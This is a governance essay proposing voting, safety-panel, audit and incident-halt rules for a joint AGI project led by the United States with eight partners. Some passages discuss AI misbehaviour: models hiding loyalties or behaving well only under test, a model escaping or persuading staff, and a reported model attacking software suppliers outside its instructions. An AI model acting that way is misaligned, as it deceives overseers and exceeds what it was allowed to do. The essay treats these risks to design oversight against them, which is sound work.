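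*IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance* (Bretton Woods Project, 2020) puts the United States' share of IMF votes in 2020 at 16.52%, enough to block any decision that needed 85%. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, claims that every substantive vote needs 85%, but Mountford's account and the IMF's own list contradict this. The other members held 83.48%, which on paper was enough to suspend American voting rights but not to expel the United States. If the lead state holds 52%, as in MacAskill's plan, its partners can't reach even a simple majority against it. Penalizing the lead state would therefore have to depend on how many partners support the penalty.

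The IMF's Board rarely votes. The chair judges whether enough directors agree, and the secretary keeps an informal count of how a vote would go. The IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* tells chairs to consider which majority a formal vote would require. Murilo Portugal (2023), in *Improving IMF Governance and Increasing the Influence of Developing Countries*, argues that consensus gives minorities some protection and so makes weighted voting acceptable to debtor countries. This protection is limited because everyone in the room can work out which side would win a vote.

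The Board also gets through a lot of work. Its 24 directors, who represented 185 countries when Mountford wrote, work full time at headquarters. In 2005 they dealt with 195 items about individual countries in 196 hours, compared with 350 hours for a similar number in 2001, partly because they increasingly sent round written comments before meetings. Staff also prepare each loan under policies the Board has already set and bring it to the Board only when approval is likely, so the hour or so the Board spends on each item is only the last part of a longer process. Even so, full-time representatives with agreed policies could probably handle an AGI project's decisions much faster than ministers who meet twice a year.

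### Four tests

Four questions help sort the candidate decisions: whether the project can reverse the decision, how much it could harm partners, how often it comes up, and how quickly someone must decide. Partners have a strong claim to a vote when a decision is harmful and hard to reverse, but the delay from voting does more damage when the decision is frequent or urgent. When a decision is both dangerous and urgent, partners can agree on a standard beforehand and let staff apply it.

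*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a similar distinction for a project run by the US government alone. A board of technical experts would make reversible, lower-risk decisions by simple majority, such as approving a new testing method or changing what staff must report. Decisions with larger and possibly irreversible effects, such as using a new model internally or resuming training after a pause, would require a supermajority, so stopping would be easier than starting again.

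The paper also proposes a supermajority vote at several checkpoints for each model: before and after the main training, before internal use, and whenever the model gets access to more systems or data. A project that built seven models a year would hold at least 28 votes. That is probably too many for nine governments, though a board of experts working on site might manage it.

The paper also proposes limiting the board to technical safety and leaving strategy to politicians, though it acknowledges that the two overlap. A joint project could divide decisions between experts and governments in the same way.

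### Three ways of deciding

The following illustrative design draws on the cases and proposals, and its numbers would be open to negotiation. It assumes MacAskill's nine founders (the United States and eight partners). A manager, whom the United States could appoint with its majority, runs the project and makes all ordinary decisions. Three procedures cover the other decisions.

- **Joint vote.** The governments decide. A proposal needs the United States and any five of its eight partners, so any four partners can block it. A strict joint vote needs the United States and seven partners, so any two can block it.
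- **Safety panel.** Nine experts work full time at the project. The United States names three, the partners together name three, and these six choose the other three. Stopping something takes five votes, and allowing a risky step takes six.
- **Act first.** Staff or the host government act immediately, and the panel reviews the action afterwards.

Joint votes count states instead of equity shares, so nobody can buy influence over reserved decisions. The United States might dislike this. Forethought suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because other members would not accept weighted voting. But a joint vote would give the United States a veto, which no single partner would have.

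| Decision | Reversible? | Possible harm to partners | How often | Time available | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Yes | High | Yearly | Months | Joint vote |
| Largest training runs | Partly | High | A few times a year | Weeks | Panel |
| Internal deployment | Partly | High | Every few weeks | Days | Panel |
| External deployment | Partly | High | Every few weeks | Days | Agreed standard, open to objection |
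| Access for partners | Yes | High | Daily | Hours | Fixed right, no vote |
| Release of weights | No | Very high | Rarely | Months | Strict joint vote |
| Model specification | Partly | Very high | Once per generation of models | Weeks | Joint vote on its limits |
| Location and oversight of compute | Slowly | High | Yearly | Months | Joint vote |
| Military use | Often not | Very high | Unknown | Minutes to months | Treaty bans, with the rest left to each state |
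| Membership and expulsion | Partly | High | Rarely | Months | Joint vote to admit, special rule to expel |
| Incident response | Yes, if the response is a halt | High | Unpredictable | Minutes | Act first |
| Amendments | Only by another amendment | Very high | Rarely | Months | Strict joint vote |

Governments would hold perhaps five votes in a normal year, and the panel a dozen or so.

### Standards, training and internal use

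Most of the other rules depend on the safety standards, which the governments would adopt by joint vote and review every year. Each standard would specify a test, who runs it, and the result that stops work. If members could not agree on an update, the old standard would stay in force. The manager could not start a training run larger than that standard covers, so the lead state would have no reason to prefer a deadlock.

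Nobody knows how to test for some of the worst dangers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* criticises companies' safety frameworks for leaving thresholds vague, and governments might also agree on vague wording to avoid a dispute. The staff who interpret that wording would then make the real decision. One partial remedy from the paper is to require staff to report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level that stops work. Partners would then have time to make the standard more precise.

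The manager could start most training runs without the panel's approval, which would be needed only for a run that used at least four times as much effective compute as the largest one so far. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as extra chips. According to the same paper, OpenAI's framework required new tests after each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. Over a hundredfold increase, these rules would lead to six, three and two reviews respectively.

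A threshold like this could miss a lot, because developers can also add abilities through many smaller experiments or by training an existing model further. The manager's own staff would do the measuring, so partners would need engineers in the project who could check the figures. The panel would also need the right to review a run below the threshold if early results were alarming.

Internal deployment is harder because speed matters most here. Staff may want to use a new model the same day to write code for its successor. In this design, they could test it immediately on computers with no outside connection. The panel would then have two days to approve its use for particular purposes, such as finding software faults or designing experiments. Each major new purpose, or connection to an outside network, would need another approval.

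The United States, as lead state, would object that even two days is too long if a rival is about to overtake it, and that foreign experts should not be able to slow American research. Seven two-day delays a year would add up to two weeks, which is small unless the competition is extremely close. But the panel could also refuse approval, which would set the work back much further. Partners would have to persuade the United States that this risk is worth taking, because a rule that covered only external release would let the manager use a dangerous model internally for months.

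### One release, day by day

Epoch AI found that the lead on its index of AI capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted 49 days. If partners could delay a release for 60 days, as Europe could delay some Intelsat decisions, the delay would last longer than a typical lead.

Suppose staff finish testing a model on day 0. The left side of the comparison shows a slow but plausible vote, and the right side shows a standard that governments adopted months earlier.

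| Day | A vote on every release | A standard agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff send the test results to nine governments | Staff certify that the model meets the standard, and partners' experts, who watched the tests, get the full results |
| 5 | Governments are still studying the results | The objection period ends, and the release goes ahead if nobody has objected |
| 12 | Two governments ask for tests of their own | If there was an objection, the panel rules on it |
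| 30 | The first vote fails | Customers have had the model for 18 to 25 days, or staff are fixing a fault that the panel confirmed |
| 49 | A typical lead ends | Staff may be testing the next model |
| 60 | A lower threshold applies and the release passes | |

Any two partners could object, but they would have to identify a test the model failed or a danger the standard did not cover. The panel would then have seven days to decide. If one release in five drew an objection, models that passed would wait 6.4 days on average, or about 13% of a typical lead. Even if two partners objected every time, a model that passed would wait only 12 days. Objections could therefore delay the project but could not stop it unless the panel agreed with them.

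A vote doesn't have to take 60 days. Governments that agree can sign on the same day, as the F-35 partners did. But customers and engineers need to plan, and they can't count on a quick vote.

The seven-week figure is also an imperfect guide, because it comes from companies competing in an open market, while MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly and a much longer lead. And delaying a model's sale doesn't stop staff from using it to build the next one, so the project would lose customers and publicity more than research time. A 60-day wait might therefore be tolerable for an especially dangerous model.

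The more serious weakness of the agreed standard is that a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought of. The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra attacking software suppliers outside its instructions only because testers had looked for such behaviour. So if the panel finds a new danger by five votes, the release would stop, and restarting it would take six votes. The United States would need three votes besides those of its own experts to restart the release, and its partners' experts would need one vote besides their own to block the restart.

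### Access and published weights

Partners should be able to use what they paid for without winning a vote, so in this design the treaty lets them use each model, up to their share of compute, as soon as the lead state's government agencies start using it outside the project. The 14-day limit on emergency suspensions, suggested by the F-35 case, would apply to this access.

American law is the biggest obstacle. A president who believed that spies had broken into a partner's systems would probably cut that partner off whatever the treaty required, and might be right to do so. A working copy in the partner's own data centre would reduce the harm of being cut off. But it would also give the spies more to steal, so the clause could increase the danger in the very case where Washington wanted to use its power to cut the partner off.

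Publishing weights is the clearest candidate for a strict vote, since nobody can take them back. The weights stay private unless the United States and seven partners agree to publish them. Under this rule, two cautious governments could block the release of even an old, harmless model that others would find useful. The rule would also leave researchers and small companies dependent on the project. The manager could therefore publish any model that the panel finds no more dangerous than those already free to download. This exception would matter a lot if free models stayed only months behind the best closed ones.

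### Loyalty and military use

Governments would vote jointly on what the model specification must forbid. The list could be short: no loyalty to one country or person, no help in evading the treaty, and no hiding the model's actions from auditors. The manager would write the rest of the specification. Training of a new generation could not begin until members had agreed on these limits, which would close the gap in MacAskill's draft.

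Partners may find it easier to agree on the words than to find out whether the model follows them. A model could be loyal to one government only in rare situations that testers never try, or it could detect a test and behave well during it. Partners' experts should therefore see the training data and the instructions staff used, as well as the finished model. Even then, they could miss a carefully hidden loyalty.

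Military use scores high on harm and is often irreversible, so the tests favour a strict joint vote. Judging by the space station talks, the United States is very unlikely to accept one. A treaty might instead ban a few uses outright, including attacks on other members and the use of AI to keep a government in power illegally. Changing the list of bans would require a strict joint vote. Each state would decide on other military uses of its own share of compute. Cleared officials from every founder would receive regular briefings on military work, much as NATO members discuss nuclear plans.

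This is the weakest part of the design. Partners could not inspect most classified work, and the United States would be judging its own compliance. But a stronger rule could also fail in a crisis, because the American government would not wait for five partners to agree before using its best model to defend against a rival's cyberattack. Partners that consider American military dominance the main danger of AGI would have good reason to stay out of the project.

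### Compute, membership and amendments

The treaty would set where the project's data centres go, and changes would need a joint vote. The manager would still run the centres day to day, but partners would have a permanent right to inspect every site. A fixed division of chips between countries could slow the project, because electricity and building permits are easier to get in some countries than in others. If half of the chips had to be abroad at all times, a late power station in Germany could leave chips idle in Texas. The treaty could let the foreign share fall to 40% for up to a year without partners' consent.

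Admitting a new member would require a joint vote. This would let the United States, or any four partners, keep out a country for commercial or political reasons, and most of the world would have no way to appeal. The founders could publish the conditions for joining and ask the panel to check whether an applicant's security meets them, though the final decision would still be political.

Expelling one of the nine founders would take six votes from the other eight, following the rule suggested by Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. This rule would protect weaker members from the lead state, the United States, better than it would punish the lead state. The United States could not veto its own expulsion, but half the chips would be on its soil, so expelling it would in practice only mean that six partners stopped their payments and ran their own data centres without it.

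Amendments would need a strict joint vote, and no amendment could reduce a member's compute share or right of access without its consent. A treaty that is hard to change could soon be out of date. Rules written in 2020, for example, would not have suited the models of 2026. The treaty should therefore contain the members' rights and the voting rules, while compute limits and test scores should go in the safety standards, which members can update by ordinary joint vote.

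### Incidents

Nobody should have to wait for a vote to stop a model that is escaping or attacking someone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that even junior technical staff be able to halt a training run by telling one designated colleague, who stays away from the model so that it can't persuade them to ignore a warning. Whoever requested the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and senior officials would have to approve a longer halt.

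Someone could use this power for sabotage or raise constant false alarms. Suppose 500 staff can stop a run, and each has a 2% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year. The project could expect ten false alarms a year, and if managers resolved each within an hour, it would lose ten hours. Requiring senior approval before the first halt would save those hours but could be disastrous in a real emergency. The project would lose more time to halts that nobody could resolve quickly.

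Partners might also want the right to stop a run on their own. If each founder could order one 24-hour halt a year, the project would lose at most nine days. A longer halt would need five votes on the panel, and restarting after it would need six. The United States might fear that a partner would use its halt at the worst moment in a race, and could ask that the panel be able to cut a halt short.

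Partners would also have to hear about incidents quickly. The paper suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A joint project could send the same alert to all nine governments at the same time. The alert would still depend on someone noticing the problem, which took OpenAI almost two months in the Medicare case.

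### Keeping ordinary decisions from emptying the list

The manager would still control staffing, schedules and the annual budget. It could call a public release an "extended test", divide a large training run into several small ones, or give safety testers too few chips to finish their work. Partners might never get to vote on anything important, even if they kept every vote they were promised.

The treaty should therefore specify who decides whether a decision is reserved. Any two partners could refer the question to the panel, which would have three days to answer. Meanwhile, the manager could take only reversible steps. The space station's rules don't assign anyone to settle such questions.

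Partners can use this right only if they know what is happening. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes giving the project's board the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and people. It also proposes requiring staff to report at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. In a joint project, partners should get these reports at the same time as American officials, along with records of how many chips each activity used, which would make it hard to hide a run split into five parts.

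Reports can leave things out, so partners also need their own people inside the project. At least two staff from partner countries could work in every team that trains, tests or guards the models. They should do the team's regular work, because a visiting official sees what the host chooses to show. Staff who work on releases every day would recognize that a "test" with a million users was really a release. Their own governments should pay them, so that the manager could not end their careers for reporting it.

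After the Khan theft, the United States could fairly call this a security risk and might use it as an excuse to keep partners' staff out of the most important teams. A two-person rule for access to the weights would reduce the risk but not remove it.

The last safeguard is an independent audit. The paper recommends separate teams for checking whether staff follow the safety rules and for estimating the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. People who want a model released may otherwise lower their estimate of the risk. In a joint project, the governments could appoint the chief auditor by joint vote for a fixed term and provide an audit budget that the manager can't cut.

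Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to three experts outside their chain of command, as staff at the US nuclear regulator can. A representative could speak for them to keep their names secret. It is untested whether existing American law protects people who use such channels, so the treaty should protect them explicitly.

These measures would help partners discover an abuse, but partners would also need a way to respond. If the auditor confirmed that the manager had deliberately avoided a reserved decision, every release for the next six months could require a joint vote. The lead state would lose the fast procedure it had wanted most, and partners could impose the penalty without leaving the project or shutting down a data centre.
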